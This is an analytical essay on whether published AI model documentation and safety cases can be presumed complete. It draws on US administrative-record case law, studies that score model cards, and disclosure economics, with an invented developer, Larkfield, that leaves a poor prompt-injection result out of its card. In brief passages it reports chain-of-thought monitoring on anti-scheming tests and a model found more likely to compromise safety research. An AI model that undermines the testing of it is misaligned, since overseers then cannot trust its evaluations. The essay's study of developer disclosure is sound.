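# Whether published AI model documentation and safety cases can be presumed complete, and how that presumption is rebutted

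## What the documents are and what presuming them complete means

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents describing what a model is for, which tests they ran, how it performed, and why they thought it acceptable to release. Customers, researchers and regulators read these documents in place of the underlying evidence, most of which stays inside the company. When a document doesn't mention a problem, it is easiest for readers to assume there was none to report. Presuming a document complete means treating it as containing everything it should until someone shows otherwise. Whether this presumption is reasonable depends on the kind of document, what "complete" means, and what it takes to rebut the presumption.

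### The documents

A model card is a developer's published description of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Researchers proposed the format in 2018. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, describe it as a short text that accompanies a model and explains how to use it responsibly, written mainly for data scientists and machine-learning engineers. They say that over half of the repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, have incomplete documentation.

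A system card is a longer release document that also covers safety tests, safeguards and the decision to deploy. Sidhpurwala and colleagues trace the idea to Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises in the whole product (data, model, interface, filters) more than in the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their leading models, while Microsoft publishes similar material in its Transparency Notes. Businesses that adopt a system use the card to rule out unsuitable applications, decide where a person must check the output, and fill in their own impact assessments.

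OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is typical of published model documentation. It outlines the training data and reports results on disallowed content, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, health questions and bias. Another section covers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, and how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading it. The card was not final when OpenAI published it on March 5, and OpenAI updated the chain-of-thought section on April 24.

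In the same card, OpenAI applies its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and applied the matching safeguards. A developer writes its framework before it builds the models the framework covers, and outsiders use it to judge whether the developer kept its commitments.

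Some developers also issue periodic risk reports, which are arguments about how much risk their models pose. The developer often removes passages from the published version and marks these redactions. A risk report suits a reader who wants the developer's overall judgment more than the results for one release.

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that people can use its system in a particular setting without unacceptable risk. The reader of a safety case must decide whether the system may run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and expects developers to write safety cases for their own technical and deployment settings. In 2024, AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than those available then, and it began work on partial sketches. A result missing from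 a model card leaves the reader uninformed, but a result missing from a safety case may remove a step the conclusion depends on.

### Three senses of "complete"

An invented company, Larkfield, releases an assistant called Wren that reads a customer's email and drafts replies. Larkfield's system card follows a template with twelve headings and has text under every one. In the section on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read, Larkfield accurately reports that Wren resisted 98% of attacks.

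Larkfield's engineers had also run the attacks with Wren connected to a calendar, which is how most customers use it, and resistance fell to 71%. They blamed a faulty test set-up, never repeated the run and left it out of the card. Nobody at the company had checked how Wren handles email threads that mix two languages, where it sometimes attributes one person's promises to another.

The card is list-complete because every item on the required list has an entry. It is not knowledge-complete, because it omits something relevant that the developer knew, the 71% calendar result. It is also not risk-complete, because it does not cover every risk that exists. Adding the calendar result would make the card knowledge-complete but would not address the mixed-language failure. Both gaps could have arisen without anyone at Larkfield lying.

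Each sense calls for a different check. Anyone who has the list can check a card against it in an afternoon, but someone must first write the list, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that developers share no standard structure. A developer may also change its own list. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported that its monitors had become worse at reading the model's reasoning in two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. It suspected that grading faults explained much of the drop, and said it would leave both groups out of future cards until it had repaired them. Unlike Larkfield, OpenAI published the unfavorable figures and its doubts about them, but a later card could omit both groups and still match OpenAI's own shortened list.

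Checking whether a card is knowledge-complete requires access to the developer's files and staff. No one can certify that a card is risk-complete, because that would require knowing about failures nobody has looked for. Developers do not always claim that their cards cover every risk, so a reader who presumes this may be presuming something the publisher has disclaimed. OpenAI, for example, calls its capability evaluations "a lower bound", since further prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that the tests missed.

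### What a rebuttable presumption does

A rebuttable presumption is a rule for making decisions when evidence is missing. Once one fact is established, the decision-maker treats a second fact as true until someone produces enough evidence against it. Here the established fact is that the developer published a card, and the presumed fact is that the card contains what it should. The presumption adds no information about the card, but it requires anyone who disputes the card's completeness to produce the evidence.

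Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to put a question in dispute. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is balanced.

Suppose a customer complains to an arbitrator that Larkfield left out a test, and the only evidence is an email in which a former engineer mentions the calendar run. If the presumption places only the burden of production on the customer, the email is probably enough. Larkfield must then persuade the arbitrator that its card is complete, and it loses if the arbitrator cannot decide. If the customer also carries the burden of persuasion, the customer loses when the arbitrator cannot decide. This could happen if Larkfield answers that the run was defective and provided no information about Wren, and the arbitrator finds both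 accounts equally plausible. If the customer must offer "clear" evidence, the customer can lose even when an omission is somewhat more likely than not.

### The administrative record

American courts have developed a presumption of this kind for government files. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, the court normally judges it on the administrative record, a file that the agency itself compiles. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs these challenges, requires courts to review "the whole record". Courts have commonly read this to mean every document that the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered, including evidence against the agency's position. Challengers cannot ordinarily demand further documents, so it matters a great deal whether the file is complete.

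A leading statement of the rule comes from *Bar MK Ranches v. Yuetter* (1993), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Forest Service had authorised the transfer of 150 elk to national forest land in Utah. Landowners with grazing permits sued and claimed that the record contained papers the agency had never considered and omitted others it had considered. The court held that an agency may not decide on its own what the record consists of, but that courts assume the agency designated the record properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The landowners had no such evidence. The Forest Service had filed sworn statements about the record, and the landowners had agreed before trial that they needed no more discovery, the process by which one side obtains evidence from the other.

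The Tenth Circuit allows limited discovery into whether a record is complete if the challenger shows that it may not be. That showing requires less than the clear evidence needed to rebut the presumption of completeness.

Two trial-court rulings from 2006 help show what it takes to rebut the presumption. In *Pacific Shores Subdivision California Water District v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, decided by the District Court for the District of Columbia, the challengers wanted to add fourteen documents to the record of a permit to breach a sandbar between two lagoons and the sea. They argued that the documents were relevant and that the Corps had them. The judge called this speculation. He said the challengers needed concrete grounds for believing that the officials who decided on the permit had considered the documents, and should have explained when the documents reached the agency, who received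 them and in what context. He also took the record's length, 1,593 pages, as a sign that it was complete.

In *California ex rel. Lockyer v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2006), a dispute over roadless areas in national forests, the District Court for the Northern District of California found the presumption of completeness rebutted even though the record filled 73 discs. Only one disc held the Forest Service's own records for the rule at issue, and the challengers pointed to a Senate report, based on Forest Service documents, that was missing from all of them. The official who compiled the record had sworn that it was complete, but his declaration showed that he had gathered what colleagues told him they had "relied upon", which is a narrower test than the law's. The judge required no showing of bad faith. She ordered the agency to add the report and the agency's internal communications,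 and to justify in a log each document it withheld as privileged.

An agency's own filings can show that its record is incomplete. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the census, which the Secretary of Commerce had attributed to a request from the Justice Department. After filing its record, the government added a memo in which the Secretary disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had himself asked whether the Justice Department would request it. Because the memo revealed a gap in the record, the trial court ordered the government to complete it, and the new documents confirmed that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered wider discovery too early, but held that the enlarged record ultimately justified it.

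Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, writes that challengers can also use contradictory public statements by officials, papers released under freedom-of-information law, unusual haste, and resignations in protest as evidence. She also reports that scholars find the required showing poorly defined and the courts inconsistent. In a case decided after *Pacific Shores*, the District Court for the District of Columbia said the presumption holds unless there is clear evidence of bad faith or gross impropriety. An honest mistake about what belongs in the file, like the Forest Service compiler's, would seem not to meet that standard, though it rebuts the presumption under the California approach.

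In *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the presumption of completeness and held that papers recording an agency's internal deliberations are generally outside the record. Judge Berzon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the presumption means only that an agency did what it was supposed to do, and that "it does not tell us what the agency is supposed to do". Likewise, presuming that a system card is complete means almost nothing until someone has specified what a card should contain.

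### Where the comparison breaks down

Even at its strongest, the administrative presumption falls well short of risk-completeness. Kranz stresses that courts presume a regular process and truthful statements of fact, but not that the decision was reasonable. The presumption is closest to a narrow form of knowledge-completeness, because *Pacific Shores* confined the record to what the decision-makers had considered. If Larkfield's engineers had never told the people who approved the release about the calendar run, and it had played no part in their decision, a record compiled under that rule could properly omit it.

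The grounds for trust also differ, because an AI developer is a private party with a product to sell, while an agency has public-law duties and a statute entitles the court to its whole record. Courts presume an agency's good faith partly out of respect for a separate branch of government and its career staff. Kranz contrasts this with lawsuits between private parties, where the same basic facts about how someone reached a decision may need extensive proof. One practical reason for the presumption does apply to AI documentation. Without it, courts would face endless disputes over small procedural errors, just as a buyer who trusted nothing in a system card would have to rerun every test.

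A court that doubts an agency's record can order the agency to complete it and can have officials questioned under oath, while an ordinary reader who doubts a system card can only write to the developer. Since the proof of an omission is usually in the developer's own files, most omissions would never come to light if readers had to present "clear evidence" without any power to obtain documents. This is a reason to require less proof from someone who challenges a system card than courts require from someone who challenges an agency's record.

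### Whether AI law contains such a presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A developer that met certain conditions was presumed to have done so. This presumption was rebuttable, but it concerned the developer's conduct rather than the completeness of its documents.

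The provision never took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state replaced the law before its start date of June 30, 2026, with one that drops the duty of care but keeps disclosure and record-keeping obligations. The law firm Davis Polk considers the new duties on developers "decidedly narrower" than the old duty and the conditions for its presumption. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, and it applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

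Other legislatures may differ, but Colorado's experience illustrates how a law can attach a presumption to a developer's behaviour without attaching one to the developer's documents. Where no statute or contract sets a rule, a reader who presumes a system card is complete does so out of habit, and nobody has fixed how much evidence should rebut that presumption.

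## Scoring documents against a list of required items

Measuring how complete a system card is requires a list of what it should contain. Several research groups have written such lists and scored published documents against them. A high score suggests that a document covers the listed items, but it is only weak evidence about what else the developer knew.

### How a score is made

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models and published their scoring weights, so a reader can follow most of the calculation. To choose the items, they drew on Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for technical documentation, and on an earlier edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. They also read the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, following a 2024 study of 32,000 cards by Liang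 and colleagues. The 100 cards had 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names and evaluation under 52, so a program looking for fixed headings would miss much of what developers had written.

Mamirov and colleagues settled on eight sections. The paper's text gives the number of subsections as 23, although its table of weights has 36 rows. They weighted each item by how much they thought it mattered for safety and governance, and the weights add up to 100. Safety evaluation accounts for 25% and critical risk, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, for 20%. Within these sections, results on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) are worth 4 points and red-teaming results, from testers who deliberately attack the model, 1 point.

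In the third step, a program writes search queries for each subsection and gathers passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. The score therefore covers all the public text the search finds, so a developer can earn points for a fact that appears only in a blog post.

Three language models then grade the passages separately. Each labels the subsection "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority label becomes the grade. The program multiplies the grades by weights and adds them up. Scoring the documentation for all 50 models cost less than $3. Mamirov and colleagues do not state how many points "Mentioned" earns or what happens when the three models each choose a different label, and they report no comparison with human graders.

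A grade of "Absent" can mean that the developer published nothing or that the search missed it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 with their own staff on 100 items for each of six companies. On average, the agent missed information that staff had found on 8 of a company's 100 items, and found information that staff had missed on 13. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The Atlas uses a different system, so these error rates may not apply to it, but they are large enough to move a company several places in a ranking.

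### What the Atlas found

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest deficits were in deception, where the models together lost 148 points, hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subsections is worth 4 points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on any one of them. The losses therefore come to 74%, 62% and 58% of the points available.

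These totals depend on the weights as well as on what developers left out. Red-teaming results are worth 1 point, so omitting them from the documentation of all 50 models would lose only 50 points. The share of each item's possible points that was lost is a better measure of how often developers omit it.

The 100 Hugging Face cards show a similar imbalance without weighting. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings.

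### A card that scores 87%

A card can score well on this scale and still lack the one result a buyer needs. Larkfield, the fictional company behind the email assistant Wren, has published a detailed card that omits how the company processed its training data, how much energy it used and whether Wren deceives users. The card has only a vague sentence on child safety. The table uses the Atlas weights, on the assumption that "Mentioned" earns half marks.

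| Section | Points available | Larkfield's points | Reason for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | 15 | |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | 6 | |
| Model data | 15 | 9 | Data processing absent (6) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | 4 | Energy use absent (1) |
| Intended use | 10 | 10 | |
| Critical risk | 20 | 18 | Child safety only mentioned (2 of 4) |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | 21 | Deception absent (4) |
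| Risk mitigations | 4 | 4 | |
| Total | 100 | 87 | |

Larkfield's prompt injection tests fall under adversarial robustness, which is worth 2 points. The card gets both points because Larkfield describes in detail the tests behind its figure of 98% resistance. It loses no points for omitting the unpublished calendar run, which showed 71% resistance.

Suppose a law firm plans to connect Wren to its lawyers' calendars and will accept it only if no more than 5% of attacks succeed. According to the card, 2% succeed, so the firm installs Wren. In the calendar run, 29% succeeded, and the firm would have rejected Wren had it known. Even if a grader learned of that run and gave Larkfield zero for adversarial robustness, the score would fall only to 85%.

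A competitor that published its own calendar result along with everything else on the list except its training data (15 points) and its architecture (4) would score 81%. The law firm could decide from the competitor's card, but a buyer who went by the scores would think Larkfield's card was better.

Mamirov and colleagues accept that developers may write to raise their scores, but argue that their graders give more credit for specific detail than for bare mentions, and that comparison with other developers and earlier versions will expose selective disclosure. These checks would catch a developer who pads a card with empty headings, but not Larkfield, whose text is specific and which has never published a calendar result, so a reader would not notice that one is missing.

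### Whether an outsider can check an entry

An item is present if the developer has written something about it, and verifiable if an outsider can check whether that information is correct. Wan and colleagues score the two separately, and far more companies met the first standard than the second. Of the 13 companies they scored, 12 published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to rule out that the model had already seen the answers. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, but only IBM let outsiders reproduce them.

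Two audits presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, assessed individual claims. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only what the developer had released with it. Only about 13 claims (21%) passed. Claims usually failed because their wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the percentage is rough because the sample is so small.

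Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded how well developers supported a larger sample of 412 claims, drawn from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. It found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different rubrics and different kinds of document, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% does not show that one group of developers is more careful. A claim that fails either audit may still be true, but the reader has to take the developer's word for it.

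Missing context is one reason a result can be hard to check. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on nine components, including what the testers examined, how much access they had, and who selected and paid them. Each component received 0 for no reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for thorough reporting. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and the scope of the test (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and the selection and payment of testers (0.15).

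This survey covers only how thoroughly people reported their tests, so a badly designed test can score well if its authors describe it fully. A report earns the full 2 points for review if its authors state that nobody reviewed their work and justify this. Even so, scoring for context would have helped the law firm. To earn full marks for scope, Larkfield would have had to state which set-up it tested, and the firm could have seen that the set-up had no calendar.

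A developer can also include a result but make it easy to overlook. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card for those two models with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. The card also included UK AISI tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had also worsened. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

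On most checklists, each decline would earn full marks as a disclosed item. Simula's complaint is about emphasis, which is more open to dispute than whether a figure appears, and its researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination, the presence of test material in training data. But when they read the cards in sequence, they noticed that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about it. A scorer who compared only the three companies' current cards would have ranked Anthropic first on contamination and missed the change.

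### What the lists require and why rankings differ

Lists of required items differ on what a developer should disclose. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) extracts 43 requirements from 26 sets of guidelines on ethics and AI, three documentation frameworks, three studies of model cards and ten actual cards. The shared requirement was to explain the quality of data and test results, and all ten cards did so. Security measures against outside threats appeared in 16 of the sets of guidelines and all three frameworks, but in none of the ten cards. A card that seems complete compared with other cards can therefore still omit much of what the guidelines include.

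Mamirov and colleagues' Atlas and Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index also divide up the subject differently. The Atlas gives up to 45 points for safety evaluation and critical risk, with separate rows for jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and so on. The Transparency Index has 100 items worth one point each, and 10 of them cover risks and model mitigations. Another 34 cover what the company used to build the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. A further 36 cover how people use the model and how the company supervises that use, including items on whistleblower protection and government contracts, for which the Atlas has no rows.

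| List | What it covers | Items | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues | Public documentation of 50 models | 36 weighted rows | Specific, detailed text |
| Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, one leading model each | 100 items of equal weight | Disclosure that meets a written definition |
| Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports | 9 components, graded 0 to 2 | Thorough reporting of how the test was done |

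xAI is the extreme case. It is among the leaders in the Atlas at about 80%, and it shares last place in the Transparency Index with 14 points out of 100. Different weights cannot explain all of this, because Wan and colleagues gave xAI no points for either risks or mitigations. They scored Grok 3, which was xAI's leading model in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed a card from that November for Grok 4.1 and noted how much of it dealt with refusals, robustness and dual-use risk. Better documentation for the newer model may account for part of the gap, and stricter definitions in the Index for another part, but the published scores do not allow anyone to separate the two.

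For Anthropic, the scoring weights probably matter more. It also reached about 80% in the Atlas, but in the Index it was in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues gave it 60% of the points for risks and 80% for mitigations, but at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into the model.

Other researchers score companies against their own promises, though a company that promises little can keep every promise and still disclose very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* ranks OpenAI first of 16 companies, with 83% against an average of 52%. But in Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index, OpenAI came second to last among the six companies scored in all three editions. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in its latest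 AI Safety Index, and its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments.

Comparing one year with another is difficult for the same reason. The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 items were new and only 9 were unchanged. The number of companies that prepared their own reports for the Index also fell, from 14 to 7. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, advises caution about the fall because the items changed. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

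### The case for scoring

Scoring is still useful, partly because it can be cheap. The Atlas costs under six cents a model to run, so a regulator could rerun it every week and notice when a developer removes something. The Transparency Index takes far longer, with its third edition taking the team a year, but two scorers working separately agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, which shows that people can apply a detailed list consistently.

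Companies also respond to scores. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first results, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. The White House study found that 11 of 16 companies scored zero on their commitment to secure model weights, the files needed to copy a model. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and attributed this partly to companies publishing new information for the Index.

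Above all, a list makes blank fields visible. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. They entered "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that a feature did not exist. This distinguishes missing documentation from a missing feature, whereas a simple score would treat them the same. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

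The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 198 of the 1,350 fields (15%) had no public information, while a version of the paper from the same month gives 227 (17%). Among the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) were blank. The figure was 64% for agents that browse the web and 43% for chat agents. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had their own system card. Staufer told the university that many developers document the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

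### What no list can detect

Scorers work from what the developer has published, so they cannot detect three kinds of fault. One is a false entry. If Larkfield had reported 98% resistance after measuring 90%, its card would still score 87%. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers disclosures about training data, distinguishes checking their accuracy from ensuring that companies publish them. It expresses doubt that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies have the expertise to check accuracy, and it recommends that lawmakers not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create the means to verify them.

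A scorer also cannot mark down a developer for omitting something that nobody thought to list. Larkfield loses no points over email threads that mix two languages, because no list includes them. Wan and colleagues later added items on synthetic training data and the protocols that agents use to communicate, but documents scored under the earlier editions lost no points for omitting these subjects.

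The remaining fault is a test that the developer ran and did not mention, such as Larkfield's calendar run. A scorer would see the same card if the run had never taken place. A list could include an item that requires developers to name every test they ran, including abandoned ones. Larkfield could then hide the calendar run only by giving an incomplete answer to a direct question, but a scorer would have no way to notice.

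## What a missing document or test result implies

A reader can learn something from a result that a developer left out, even though a checklist scorer cannot see that result. Developers with good results usually want customers to know about them, so a missing result gives readers some reason to suspect a bad one. Economists have studied how strong this suspicion should be, and it depends mainly on whether readers know that the developer ran the test and on what publishing the result would have cost the developer.

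### Why silence can point to the worst result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) analyses a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may say as little as they like but cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim after the sale. In its example, a closed box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says only that it holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers should expect an empty box.

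The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose every developer runs a safety test scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better and all scores are equally likely. If no developer publishes, readers assume that each has the average score, 0.5. Every developer that scored above 0.5 then gains by publishing. Those that stay silent average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. By the seventh round, readers assume that a silent developer scored below 0.01. In the end, only a developer that scored 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

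Economists call this process unraveling. According to Grossman, readers don't need any experience of the developer to reason this way, only to ask what kind of seller would benefit from saying so little. They can treat vague claims the same way. If Larkfield wrote that Wren resists "more than 90%" of attacks, a sceptical reader would take the figure to be about 90%.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a seller who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. He noted that the result requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data themselves. Otherwise, a developer with five good results and one bad one can publish the five, and readers will not know that there was a sixth. The theory therefore cannot justify presuming that a system card is complete, because it guarantees full disclosure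 only where readers can already detect an omission.

The assumption that readers can check what a developer publishes also fits AI documentation poorly. In Chaudhury's audit, outsiders could validate only about a fifth of developers' claims. If readers cannot check a score, a developer with a bad result could publish a false score instead of staying silent, and only the law and concern for its reputation would discourage it from lying.

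Grossman suggests warranties as a substitute when claims are too costly to verify. Larkfield could promise to compensate the law firm whenever an injection attack on Wren succeeds. In Grossman's model, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. But he assumes that buyers cannot affect whether the product fails, whereas the law firm would decide which mailboxes and calendars Wren could reach, so Larkfield might have a good reason to limit its promise even if Wren were secure.

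### When the developer may not have run the test

Readers often don't know whether a developer has a result to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not harm their firms' future earnings. He explained that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it credibly, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one. Developing this idea, Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that managers disclose some results and withhold others under this uncertainty.

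Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the general equation, which is easy to solve for evenly spread scores. Let p be the probability that the developer has a result, and let t be the score below which it stays silent. With probability 1 − p the developer has no result, and a reader's best guess at how the model would have scored is the overall average, 1/2. With probability pt the developer has a result below t, and such results average t/2. A reader who finds no result should weight the two averages by their probabilities:

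estimate = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer that scored exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so the estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

In the same model, the share of silent developers that are hiding something is pt / ((1 − p) + pt), which simplifies to 1 − √(1 − p).

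| Probability that the developer has a result | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When readers think a test is as likely as not to have been run, about seven in ten silent developers never ran it. Readers assume a silent developer's score is 0.41, only slightly below average, so a developer with a poor result loses little by withholding it. When readers are almost sure the test was run, most silent developers are withholding a result, but only developers with very bad results still do so.

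A reader should therefore draw different conclusions from different gaps in the same card. Most of Larkfield's customers connect Wren to a calendar, so a competent developer would probably have tested that set-up, and a missing result is suspicious. Few people would expect a test on email threads that mix two languages, so its absence suggests little about how Wren would perform on them. Both guesses would be right in this example, because Larkfield ran the calendar test and never thought of testing mixed-language threads.

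Larkfield's 71% would be too high to withhold on the table's scale, but real scores are rarely spread evenly. Smith proves that for any continuous spread, the threshold for withholding a score is below the average that readers expect. Readers who had just seen a figure of 98% would probably expect a calendar result close to it, so 71% could be low enough to withhold.

Larkfield's engineers had blamed the calendar result on a faulty set-up. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a similar example, in which a seller's test occasionally produces no clear result. A seller who learns that the product is poor stays silent, and buyers cannot tell this silence from an inconclusive test. A developer can end up in the seller's position without meaning to deceive anyone if its engineers look for faults only in tests with unwelcome results.

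### How a list of tests narrows the possibilities

A developer could publish a full list of the tests it ran, including abandoned ones, even if it did not publish every result. Readers would know that the developer had at least attempted each test on the list. They would be nearly certain that a result existed, so the developer could hide only the worst scores without arousing suspicion. If a test was not on the list, readers who trusted the list would conclude that there was no result to hide, which would also benefit a developer that never ran the test.

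Even when every published score is accurate, a reader needs to know how many tests were run. In Milgrom's model, a seller whose buyer can take in only a few results reports the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, with scores equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishes the best three. On average, those three scores will be 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73, while the average of all ten will be 0.5. Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst reported one. A reader who does not know about the other seven tests cannot adjust for them.

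A developer that left a test off a list of every test it ran would be making a false statement, not just staying silent. A single email about the calendar run would be enough to show that Larkfield's list was wrong, but it would not contradict a card that never claimed to name every test. A challenger therefore needs less evidence to rebut the presumption of completeness when the developer has published such a list.

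### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The theory also assumes that readers think about why a developer would stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted on what they had been told. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that they were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

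In the laboratory game, senders' decisions to withhold information were closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. But the game did not include journalists, competitors or expert buyers, who may read a system card more critically than the receivers read the senders' messages.

Suppose instead that every developer in the earlier example has a result, and that half of readers are trusting and assume a silent developer's score is average, while the other half reason correctly. If developers care about the average opinion across all readers, they will hide every score below 0.33. Even if only a quarter of readers are trusting, developers will hide scores below 0.2. The sceptical readers infer that silent developers have low scores, but they cannot force disclosure while enough other readers assume those scores are average.

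Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked scepticism when they had no repeated feedback. Readers of system cards similarly rarely find out what a developer withheld, so they have few chances to learn that they were too trusting.

There is also evidence that companies disclose more bad news than the theory predicts. Smith cites research finding that models of this kind could not explain how often managers issue unfavorable earnings forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear lawsuits if they say nothing. AI developers sometimes behave this way too. OpenAI published its monitors' worse results in the GPT-5.4 card, and Anthropic reported that resistance to prompt injection had declined. Readers can reasonably be less suspicious of silence from a developer that regularly publishes unfavorable results, although it could still be withholding worse ones.

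### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted this with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the release appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

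Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, weeks after releasing the model. In the card, Google said that it issues one detailed technical report for each model family and would publish the next once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

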